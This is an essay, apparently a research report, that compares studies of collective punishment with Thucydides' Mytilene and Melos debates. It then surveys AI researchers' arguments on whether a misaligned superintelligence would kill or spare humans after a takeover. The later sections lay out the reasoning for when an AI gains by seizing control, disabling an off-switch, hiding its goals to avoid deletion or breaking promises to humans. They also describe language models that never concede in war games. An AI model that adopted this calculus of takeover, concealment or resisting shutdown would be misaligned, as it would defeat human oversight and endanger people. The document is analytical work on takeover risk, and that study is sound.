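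Shelling reduced attacks in Chechnya, but bombing strengthened the rebels in Vietnam. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Chechen villagers could put pressure on small local bands, while Vietnamese villagers faced a disciplined party with outside support. The same difference mattered at Mende and Scione, since a population can turn against a revolt only if it is strong enough to confront the people running it.

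They also point out that the two studies measured different things. A village with few rebel attacks may be one the rebels have lost, or one they hold so firmly that they have nobody to attack. In Chechnya the first is generally more likely, because the number of active fighters fell from more than 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. But we can't infer from this what happened in any particular village.

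### Punishing the innocent with the guilty

Diodotus warned that if Athens killed the people of Mytilene along with the oligarchs, the people of other cities would join the next revolt. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested a similar idea with data on the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005. The Israeli army carried out punitive demolitions of the homes of suicide attackers and of people suspected or convicted of involvement in violence. It also carried out precautionary demolitions of houses because of their location, such as near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road, whatever their owners had done.

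The researchers counted the suicide attackers who came from each of 16 districts each month, and checked whether the number changed after demolitions there. Each additional punitive demolition was followed by about 6 per cent fewer attackers in the next month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, went with a fall of 11.7 per cent. The effect faded after the first month and did not reach neighbouring districts.

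The percentages make this sound like a more powerful policy than it was. There were 150 attackers in 1,008 district-months:

150 ÷ 1,008 = about 0.15 attackers per district per month

0.15 × 0.059 = about 0.009 fewer attackers for each house

At that average rate, the army would have had to demolish more than a hundred houses to prevent one attack. Each house had six or seven residents, so over seven hundred people would have lost their homes. Both numbers would be lower in the most violent districts, where there were more attackers to deter.

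Precautionary demolitions seemed to have the opposite effect. Each one was followed by about 5 per cent more attackers, and an increase of eight houses (one standard deviation) by 48.7 per cent more. This finding fits Diodotus's argument best, but it is much less reliable than the other. The data on these demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were just 28 suicide attackers in all. The result is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance, only if the researchers leave out Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army carried out more than half of the demolitions. It also loses significance when they count attackers by town or village instead of by district.

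Freedman and Klor (2022), in *When Deterrence Backfires*, looked for a change in ordinary Palestinians' opinions that might link demolitions to attacks. They combined data on the same demolitions with 25 opinion polls of about 1,200 people each. After precautionary demolitions, fewer people in the district supported peace talks or Fatah, the more moderate of the main parties, and the change lasted at least twelve weeks. The effect was small, as an increase of one standard deviation in demolitions lowered support for talks by about one percentage point from an average of 62 per cent. Freedman and Klor also found that more attacks followed where demolitions had hardened opinion.

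They report that punitive demolitions did not affect opinion, and most of their estimates support this. But when they put both kinds of demolition into one calculation, punitive demolitions in the previous four weeks significantly reduced support for talks, a result they overlook in the article's text. The effect had disappeared by eight weeks, so it may be due to chance, but the contrast between the two policies is less clear than they suggest.

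These studies call punitive demolitions "selective", although the suicide attacker was already dead and the people who lost their home were his parents, brothers and sisters, or his wife and children. Most of them had presumably attacked nobody. These demolitions differed from those near the Egyptian border in that an attacker could protect his family by not attacking, and a family could sometimes protect itself. Israeli officials told of relatives who had contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save the house.

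The evidence tentatively suggests that punishment backfires when people cannot avoid it by anything they or those close to them do. It does not show that punishing innocent people always backfires. The finding is close to Diodotus' argument against Cleon's decree, under which ordinary Mytileneans who had forced the surrender would have died with the men who planned the revolt.

### Penalties that leave nothing to lose

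In the mid-1990s, 24 American states passed "three-strikes" laws, which imposed life imprisonment or a very long sentence for a third serious crime. Under such a law, an offender with two convictions who robs a shop may already face life in prison, so he has little more to lose by killing the only witness. Graduated penalties are meant to prevent this problem.

Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared homicides over time in states with and without the laws. They found 10 to 12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 per cent more in the long run, with increases in almost all of the 24 states that had the laws. They think a few criminals were killing victims and witnesses to avoid resistance and identification.

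Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, repeated the analysis with cities instead of states. ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study* reports that they found a rise of 13 to 14 per cent in the short term and 16 to 24 per cent in the long term across 188 cities.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both teams studied the same laws. Moody, Marvell and Kaminski note in *Unintended Consequences* (2002) that all of these laws took effect within 25 months, between December 1993 and January 1996. Anything else that changed in those states at about that time could have produced the same pattern in both sets of data.

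The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a state with 1,000 homicides a year, the long-run estimate implies 230 to 290 extra killings. That is a lot for "a few criminals" who have two serious convictions, are committing a third crime and decide to kill because of the sentence. Some offenders may reason this way, but probably not enough to account for about a fifth of all homicides. Neither study checked whether individual killers had been facing a third strike.

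The laws also bear on Diodotus' claim that harsher penalties deter very little. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, published a review whose author reran the data from several of the best studies of deterrence, including work on California's three-strikes law. He thought the prospect of prison must deter some crime, but the studies mostly showed that harsher sentences had little additional effect. This supports Diodotus' argument that harsher penalties add little deterrence, but not the broader claim that punishment doesn't deter at all. However, the studies concerned longer prison terms, and a city choosing between tribute and extermination faced a much larger difference.

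Rulers who are losing power are a closer parallel to the oligarchs of a besieged city. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric, in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), compared leaders responsible for atrocities with other leaders. For a long time, both could go into comfortable exile. In 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, during a visit to London, and governments agreed to set up an international criminal court. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been much less likely than others to go into exile. If they cannot leave safely, they have more reason to stay and fight.

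Athens created the same incentive when it executed the leading Mytileneans. The main difficulty is that few leaders fall from power in any one year, and those who have committed atrocities differ from the rest in other ways. They may have more enemies at home, for example, or fewer friends abroad. But differences that existed before 1998 cannot easily explain the change after it.

Research on soldiers comes closest to what Diodotus said about sieges. Ryan Grauer, in *Why Do Soldiers Give Up?* (2014), argues that soldiers want to survive, so they are more likely to surrender if they expect the enemy to treat prisoners well. Todd Lehmann and Yuri Zhukov, in *Until the Bitter End?* (2019), used data on battles between states since 1939 and found that soldiers were more likely to surrender if others in their army had recently done so. Each soldier's chances depend on whether the men beside him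 will keep fighting, so news of a surrender elsewhere makes resistance look less worthwhile.

Soldiers in a collapsing army may surrender in one battle after another because they are short of food or badly led, not because they have heard of other surrenders. But if news of surrender does lead others to surrender, an enemy who kills his prisoners loses surrenders in later battles as well as that day. The Athenians gained at Mytilene because the people there could still hope that surrender would save them.

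### Violence on a larger scale

The studies give Cleon some support. Brutality can reduce resistance for a while, as in Chechnya, and penalizing attackers' families may deter a few attackers for a month. The studies give more support to Diodotus' warning about treating the innocent like the guilty, mostly because of the work on Vietnam. His claim that people without hope of mercy resist longer fits the behaviour of leaders and soldiers, though the figures on three-strikes laws are weak evidence for it.

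None of this violence was on the scale of Melos. Lyall counted at least 265 deaths from the 159 artillery strikes, fewer than two per strike. The Israeli army destroyed houses, and the American states sent people to prison. Nearly everyone survived in every case, and the researchers measured what the survivors did next.

Greater violence may have a different effect. Zhukov also studied repression in Chechnya, month by month from 2000 to 2012, and checked the results against data from 71 other countries. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, he concluded that a government does worst if it uses some violence but not enough, because it has made itself hated and the rebels can still hit back. A government that keeps effective surveillance and control has a good chance of resisting a violent challenge. But governments decide how much violence to use partly by how the war is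 going, so the pattern does not prove that more violence would have saved the ones that failed.

Lyall gives an example of very heavy violence succeeding. In one South Vietnamese province, shelling drove so many people out of the countryside that the Viet Cong lost the villages that had supplied them. One insurgent said that people hated the Americans but were also frightened, so they moved to government-run camps. The shelling worked by removing people from the places where they could help the rebels, not by making them loyal. That is closer to what the Athenians did at Melos than to anything Cleon said about setting an example.

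A victor who could kill everyone would be even further from these cases, because he would have no survivors to deter or to drive into revolt. Almost all of the modern evidence comes from governments that could not or did not want to kill everyone, and that had to go on living with the people they punished.

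## What do AI researchers say about whether an AI that seized control would kill people or spare them?

Some AI researchers worry that a superintelligence could take control from humans and then be able to kill everyone. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might take control to achieve them. Researchers who share this worry disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Nobody has seen such a takeover, so their probabilities are guesses, and their reasons matter more than the numbers.

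### Why an AI might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that even an AI completely indifferent to people would have a reason to kill them, because living things contain energy it could use. There is far more energy elsewhere, but he doesn't think this would keep people safe, since the AI could take both. People would also die if the AI enclosed the sun to capture its energy, because the Earth would freeze.

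Soares also argues that an AI might kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but a rival AI could be a real threat. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than running a surveillance system that people were constantly trying to outwit.

Under the energy argument, behaving well would do little to protect people, because the AI would want what they are made of and what they live on. Under the argument about antagonists, their safety would depend on their behaviour, or at least on what they are able to do. But a promise not to build another AI would give little assurance while people still knew how to build one, so they would have to lose that ability before surrender made them safe.

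Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by saying that humans have not yet found a better use for the matter in a cow. The number of horses fell sharply once people had cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI would spare humans if it liked having them around, but he thinks that making it care about them even slightly would be almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

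Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, expanded the case into a book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue that developers cannot directly give an AI a desire to help people and can only reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as people's approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might discover that it could get more approval by drugging people. Or it might have developed an odd preference best satisfied by something that resembles human flourishing about as much as sucralose resembles sugar.

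This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would want what is best for people, but a weaker reason to think it would want nothing that living people could provide. An AI that wanted human approval, for example, would need humans of some sort. Soares grants that an AI may well care a little about something like humans, but he suspects it would replace people with a version it preferred, which he counts as killing them.

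### What it would cost to spare people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares's argument in a comment on the post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have by killing people rather than sparing them, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that kept the Earth habitable while it built its industry might lose about a month, which would hardly matter if it went on to use the resources of other stars.

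If sparing humanity took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, the AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He finds it hard to be confident that an AI would not care even this much about the civilisation that made it.

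Christiano nevertheless puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. He thinks the most likely reason is war between powerful AIs, because even a month's delay from sparing people could be fatal to an AI that is still fighting a rival, though it would matter little to one that had already won. A fairly weak AI might also kill people to carry out threats meant to make them back down, or because it had no other way of being sure that they were harmless. Or an AI might have goals that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers all of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all.

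Christiano thinks human resistance matters mainly while the AI is weak, because a very powerful AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion adds that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being. This is a strong answer to Soares's argument about antagonists, because an AI that could be sure of killing everyone could probably also watch them. Killing would still have one advantage, since the AI would have to do it only once, while the guards would have to avoid ever failing.

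Soares replied that he did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, that removes the reason Christiano thought most likely to lead an AI to kill people. It also removes one of the reasons Soares himself gave, since an AI with such a lead would have less to fear from a rival that humans might build.

### Greenblatt's estimates

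In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die as a result. He puts the chance of extinction in that scenario, meaning that every human is dead within 300 years, at about 25 per cent. He also counts as dead anyone whose mind is changed so drastically, without their informed consent, that they effectively become someone else.

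Greenblatt describes three ways in which people might die:

| Cause | How many people would die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a large share die; about 30% of people on average | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants people dead | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25% of people on average, if industrial growth has not already caused extinction | 5% |

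He combines the figures roughly as follows, where 35 per cent is the share of people who die if humanity as a whole survives:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = about 0.51

Most of the disagreement is about industrial growth. Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks the AI could keep people alive for less than a billionth of its eventual resources, perhaps in shelters while it boiled the oceans. He puts the chance that it would have at least a small motive to do so at 85 per cent. The motive could come from its training, or from aliens or other powerful beings who would reward it for sparing people. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs or never got round to it:

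0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

So most people would survive industrial growth in about 70 per cent of cases, and he raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care much more, or might not want to expand quickly. One reader commented that he could not put the chance of an AI caring even slightly above 10 to 15 per cent. If 12 per cent replaces 85 per cent in the same multiplication, most people would survive industrial growth in only about 10 per cent of cases. Nobody has evidence that would settle which estimate of caring is closer to the truth.

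Another objection, raised in the discussion below another copy of the notes, is that caring slightly about something does not mean devoting a small share of one's resources to it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that would rather have another galaxy than a living humanity might kill everyone, even if it slightly preferred people alive to people dead.

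Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up that billionth. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. That is true of most humans, but an AI might not have acquired the same reluctance. The fact that sparing people takes few resources would save them only if the AI had goals that a small share of resources could satisfy, or rules against killing that it did not trade off against everything else.

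Small motives to spare people would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when the AI might lose everything by holding back. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people because they would find it harder to win otherwise. An AI that had not yet secured full control might also exterminate most people to protect the power it had. But he says the AI might show restraint if it needed human allies for a while, because killing people would make allies harder to find.

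In 2026 a critic replied that Greenblatt had left out how people would react. If they saw the oceans starting to boil, they would fight desperately. They might then defeat the AI before it was strong enough, and if they failed, it would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic also thinks that societies tend to hold out until their defences fail and then collapse all at once, as when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals. On this view, an AI is unlikely to kill about half of humanity and leave the rest. The critic's estimates, which include the chance that no takeover happens, are:

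- fewer than 1 per cent of people die: 63 per cent
- between 1 and 99 per cent die: 8 per cent
- everyone dies, or the AI keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo: 29 per cent

The critic concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. That figure comes out if takeovers account for the last two outcomes and the middle one kills half of humanity:

(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 0.89

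On that reading, the AI never takes over in nearly all the outcomes with few deaths. The critic's view of what would happen after a takeover is much closer to Soares's than to Greenblatt's.

The critic is right that people would resist if they had time to understand what was happening, and Greenblatt says little about this. But resistance would give the AI a reason to exterminate people only if the resistance posed some danger, and Christiano argued that a very powerful AI could remove the danger using few resources and without killing anyone. The claim that disasters rarely kill an intermediate share of people is also doubtful. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population.

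### Bargaining while both sides can still fight

So far, the AI has already won or is about to. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, looks at an earlier stage, when AIs and humans are about equally powerful. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides can either divide some resources by agreement or fight for all of them and destroy part in the process. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of everything:

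Expected share from fighting: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for each side

Any agreement that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war. But suppose each side thinks its own chance of winning is 0.7:

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for each side, or 1.12 in total

Now no division can satisfy both sides. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about their chances in a war, because they have never fought before and nobody knows how to estimate those chances from an AI's test scores. Some people may also see no reason to bargain with AIs because they assume AIs can only be obedient tools.

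The two sides might fail to make a deal even if they agreed about the odds, because AIs are likely to become more powerful. This is a commitment problem, since an AI that accepts modest terms today could demand better ones later. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1, and that whoever wins a war now keeps the surviving 0.8 in both. If the humans' chance of winning is 0.8 now but will fall to 0.2 in the second period, they compare:

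War now: 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28

Peace now: at most 1 + (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.16

The humans do better by attacking, even if the AI offers them everything in the first period, because in the second period they can count only on what they could get by fighting. Goldstein's examples include Sparta's fear of Athens before the Peloponnesian War and Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He adds that the most important agreements would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would put itself at the mercy of the humans who held it.

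Goldstein's third concern is that a war between humans and AIs would become total. Enemies often limit a war by observing boundaries that both can recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side has some reason to spare the other's civilians because it has civilians of its own. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return. He suggests creating some such boundaries, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing centre.

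Goldstein does not apply this analysis to AIs that are far stronger than humans. He compares such AIs to people stepping on anthills, who lose almost nothing by it and so have no reason to bargain. His model may help explain how humans and AIs could end up at war, but it cannot show what a superintelligence would do after winning.

### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a way to make peace more attractive. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. They argue that under present law humans and human-level AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some invented scores show how this works:

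- both leave each other alone: 3 each
- one attacks and the other does not: 5 for the attacker, 0 for the victim
- both attack: 1 each

If the other side is peaceful, attacking earns 5 instead of 3. If it attacks, fighting back earns 1 instead of 0. So both sides attack, and each earns 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise between humans and AIs not to attack each other would not help, because if either side broke it there would be nobody left to sue. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, they argue, since humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable. They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might give an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer drug. Both sides would gain a little from each of billions of such deals, and would lose all future deals by going to war.

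Suppose that the prospect of trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 6. Neither side then wants to attack a peaceful partner, since attacking scores 5 and keeping the peace scores 6. But each should still attack if it expects the other to, because fighting back scores 1 and staying peaceful scores 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

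The proposal also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI could gain by leaving some work to them and spending its own time on what it does best. Soares's remark about horses is a serious objection. A horse could still pull a cart after people had cars, but many owners could no longer earn enough from it to pay for its feed. Similarly, an AI might find a human's work useful and still prefer to use the human's food, land and energy for something else. Trade could give AIs a reason to keep people alive for some time, but probably not for ever.

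*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots take over through trade, without a war and without anyone deciding to wipe out humanity. The robots win legal personhood, join the workforce and soon make and buy most of what the economy produces. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn to violence and the robots kill them "as pests", while most of the others starve.

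Critch and Tsimerman say this could happen but don't give a probability. Their robots have more rights than Salib and Goldstein propose, including the right to hold office in some countries. But the rights to own property and make contracts are enough for the robots to outbid people for land. Such rights might reduce the risk of a sudden war, but people might still starve if AIs no longer needed them, unless people kept enough political power to protect their food supply.

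### When taking over is the rational choice

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the decision from the AI's side. The AI earns one unit of reward at every step for as long as it keeps running. At each step there is a fixed chance that humans will shut it down for good. It can remove this risk by taking over, at a one-off cost. In his main example, the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a step, and the AI values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before:

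Cooperating: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = about 50

Taking over: 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 99, minus the cost

The AI therefore takes over if doing so means giving up less than about 49 steps' reward. A less patient AI, which values each step at 90 per cent of the one before and faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, would give up less than 4 steps' reward to do so. One that values each step at only half the one before would not take over even if the risk were 50 per cent.

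Saklakov then lets the humans respond. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by taking over, they should shut it down first, and if the AI knows this, it has no reason to cooperate. Confrontation is then the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices that neither side would regret given the other's choice. Peace can last only if the AI would be worse off after a takeover.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and a lot depends on that. Suppose that it costs one step's reward and that humans shut the AI down if it fails. If *s* is its chance of success, it takes over only when:

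99*s* − 1 > 50.25, so *s* > about 0.52

If humans cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent a step, cooperating becomes worth about 91 to the AI, and a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 0.93. So humans could make a takeover less attractive by threatening the AI less, as well as by making a takeover harder or giving the AI better values. But reducing the threat of shutdown would also make humans slower to stop an AI that was already doing harm.

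The model also does not cover what happens to people afterwards. Saklakov counts both disabling an off-switch and seizing power by force as confrontation, and an AI could disable an off-switch without hurting anyone.

### When humans are the victors

The same reasoning applies if humans win and a misaligned AI faces deletion. The company that owns an AI can switch it off or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein point out that the owner has good reason to do so, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AI that understands this expects to lose everything if it reveals its goals, so it has nothing more to lose by hiding them or resisting. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening it with further punishment would do little. To give it a reason to yield, humans would have to offer something better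 than deletion, such as storing a copy or letting it pursue some of its goals on a limited budget. Like a besieged city with little hope of rescue, the AI might accept even an offer it doubted. None of this applies to an AI that does not mind deletion, or one too impatient to care about what it would lose.

### Do language models accept defeat?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how current AI systems behave when they are losing a simulated war. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action that did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

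Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which happened in about 7 per cent of choices. Threats did not work well. After one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other backed off only a quarter of the time.

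GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won three-quarters of its matches, often by escalating sharply near the end. If this carries over to other settings, a model that seems peaceful in ordinary tests might behave very differently when it expects to lose for good.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. A simpler explanation may be that a player that surrendered lost the game, and no real population would live or die by the decision. Some scenarios also included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, which gave it little reason to compromise.

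Payne's study has other limitations. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and this is how GPT-5.2 launched both of its all-out nuclear wars. The study included only 21 games, with no human players, and the models' developers have since released much stronger ones. Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such experiments have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI.

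Payne's models were also playing the role of heads of state, and nobody was threatening to delete the models themselves. An experimenter could test whether models respond to an incentive to surrender by offering lenient terms in some games and ruinous terms in others, then checking whether they surrender sooner when the terms are lenient.

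## Which Athenian argument fits a superintelligence that expects resistance?

The Athenians were debating whether to kill people who could still work for them and pay them, while other cities watched. A superintelligence might not need anyone's labour or have anyone to impress. Whether Cleon's or Diodotus's advice would suit it better depends on which of their assumptions would still be true.

### What each argument assumes

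Cleon wanted to frighten Athens' other allies. Killing people as an example works only if others hear about the deaths and believe that they will be safe as long as they obey. His warning about injured enemies applies even without onlookers, provided the survivors could do some harm.

Diodotus made more assumptions. His argument assumes that the survivors are worth having and that resistance harms the victor. It also assumes that some of the defeated are more willing than their leaders to surrender, and that they believe the victor will spare them if they do.

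The Athenian envoys at Melos said that Athens' subjects were watching to see whether a weak island could refuse to submit. This was a reason to conquer the Melians, and perhaps to punish them. But Athens could profit from killing the men only if the land was worth more without them.

A superintelligence could be in at least three positions. It might still depend on human labour and be vulnerable to attack. It might dominate humanity while rival AIs, or groups of people beyond its reach, looked on. Or it might dominate, run its industry without people and have no audience. The assumptions would hold roughly as follows:

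| Assumption | AI still needs people | AI dominates, rivals watch | AI dominates, needs nobody, unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleon: onlookers who can be frightened | yes | yes | no |
| Cleon: survivors who can do harm | yes | yes, with a rival's help | hardly |
| Diodotus: survivors worth having | some of them | perhaps | no |
| Diodotus: costly resistance | yes | a little | no |
| Diodotus: people ready to change sides | probably | perhaps | irrelevant |
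| Diodotus: a promise people believe | hard to arrange | easier if rivals value honesty | no reason to make one |
| Melos: an audience for the refusal | yes | yes | no |
| Melos: land worth more than its people | not yet | perhaps | yes, to an indifferent AI |

### While the AI still needs people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, calls AIs self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves after every human had died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build data centres. An AI that killed everyone before AIs were self-sufficient would destroy itself too. In January 2026, Cotra thought AIs would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and might within five.

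In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and his middle estimate is fifty years. Six years earlier, he had seen small robots deliver lunches at a university. They worked well but still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits are part of the reason. He also thinks AIs might not be able to run a chip factory from textbooks, because so much depends on what individual workers know about particular machines. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AIs on these tasks, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The date matters because Diodotus' argument about revenue would protect people only until then.

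It might not protect many of them. Cotra suggests that AIs with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, for the odd jobs that robots could not do. Lee thinks it would take far more, since a mine in Chile needs somebody on the spot for the jobs its robots can't do. He doesn't know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. If we take 50 million as an example:

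50 million ÷ 8 billion = about 0.6 per cent of humanity

At Mytilene, the Athenian landowners needed the farmers, who were a large part of the population. More than 99% of people might be of no use to an AI.

But a superintelligence could hardly kill everyone except the workers it needed and expect those workers to keep working. Lee hoped that people would refuse even to take orders from an AI through an earpiece. Workers who had watched everyone else die would expect to die too once robots could replace them, so they would have little to lose by wrecking the machines.

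Governments would also have weapons. A reader of the Redwood Research notes lists missile strikes, sabotage and building a competing AI as things people might try against an AI only slightly smarter than humanity. Goldstein points out that data centres may stand inside human cities, so people might have to kill many of their own side to attack them. They would hesitate to do this if they could surrender and live, but would have much less reason to hold back if they were sure to die anyway.

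This is close to what Diodotus said about sieges. An AI in this position would do better to offer terms, and to make them worse the longer people resisted. It might also offer ordinary people more than their leaders, as Athens in effect did at Mytilene, but this would be riskier than it was in 427 BC. The oligarchs at Mytilene lost control because they had armed the people. In a modern state a handful of officials control the missiles, and if the AI condemned those officials, the people could not easily stop them from firing.

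The AI might also be tempted to follow Cleon's advice and destroy one country that refused its demands, so that the others would submit. But this would work only if the others believed that submission was safe, and they would have good reason to doubt that while the AI was building robots to replace them.

The reader of the Redwood Research notes draws a different conclusion from the danger of humans fighting back. He expects the AI to release an engineered virus as soon as there are enough robots, because killing people would make everything afterward more predictable. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that an AI could often gain more by building up control gradually, since killing large numbers of people early would provoke a stronger response. They disagree less than it seems, because the reader also expects the AI to wait until it has enough robots. Before then, the AI would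 not survive killing everyone, and even killing many people would be dangerous for it.

### When usefulness has an end date

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about people who have something to sell. He imagines a completely selfish AI that wants zinc, which people mine. If the AI is too strong to punish and people can't escape it, it can take everything they have, after which they will see little point in mining more. Or it can take a regular share, as a ruler collects taxes. Suppose that it gets 10 by taking everything in the first year and 2 in each later year, or 6 every year from a tax. Thompson's condition for choosing the tax is:

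patience × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6, so patience ≥ 0.5

Patience here means how much the AI values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan, so it should prefer to tax people and keep them productive. Diodotus similarly wanted Athens to keep its allies productive and paying tribute.

The calculation changes if the AI expects to replace the miners. Suppose that its patience is 0.95, but there is an even chance each year that robots will take over the mining and human zinc will become worthless to it:

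0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

This is below 0.5, so even a very patient AI takes everything now. Thompson is describing theft rather than killing, so people in his model survive and produce a little afterwards. But a long life doesn't make an AI value people's work if it will soon have no use for that work.

Thompson also considers an AI that will have only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough for themselves until the AI paid them in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. This would give people some power as long as the AI couldn't mine the zinc itself.

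### A promise before and after victory

Suppose that victory is worth 100 points to an AI and defeat is worth nothing. People who expect to die have a 10 per cent chance of defeating it. If they believed an offer of tolerable terms, most of them would stop fighting and the risk would fall to 2 per cent:

No terms: 0.90 × 100 = 90

Terms that people believe: 0.98 × 100 = 98

The offer is worth 8 points to the AI before victory. Once the AI has won, keeping its word gains it nothing more, so if sparing people loses it even one point, it does better by cheating. People who see this will fight on, and the AI will be back at 90.

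The AI would therefore gain if it could bind itself in advance to keep the terms. If keeping them took one of its 100 points, it could expect 0.98 × 99, or about 97, still well above 90. It would come out slightly ahead even if they took 8 points. Christiano's guess, at most a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, is far below that. But nobody could enforce the AI's promise.

Desperate people might accept a promise they mostly disbelieved, as the besieged citizens did in the surrender model. But this gives the AI a reason only to make the promise, and no reason to keep it.

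According to Thucydides, the Plataeans realised too late what sort of trial they had surrendered for. They asked the Spartans either to spare them or to put them back in their previous position and let them take their chances. The request was fair, but the Spartans had no reason to grant it. People who had handed over their weapons and power stations to an AI would be just as unlikely to get them back.

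People could try to keep enough weapons to hurt the AI, though not enough to beat it without luck. Suppose this left the AI with a 5 per cent risk of defeat. It would still score 95, minus whatever it gave up under the terms, so it should prefer this arrangement to an open fight. But it would have every reason to disarm people later, when it had grown stronger. The Athenians insisted on keeping their walls in 405 because they feared the same thing from Sparta.

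An AI might also limit itself for its own gain. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their power so that their subjects would invest more, and suggests that an AI could fix its share of human output in advance for the same reason. People could believe such a promise only as long as the AI wanted their output.

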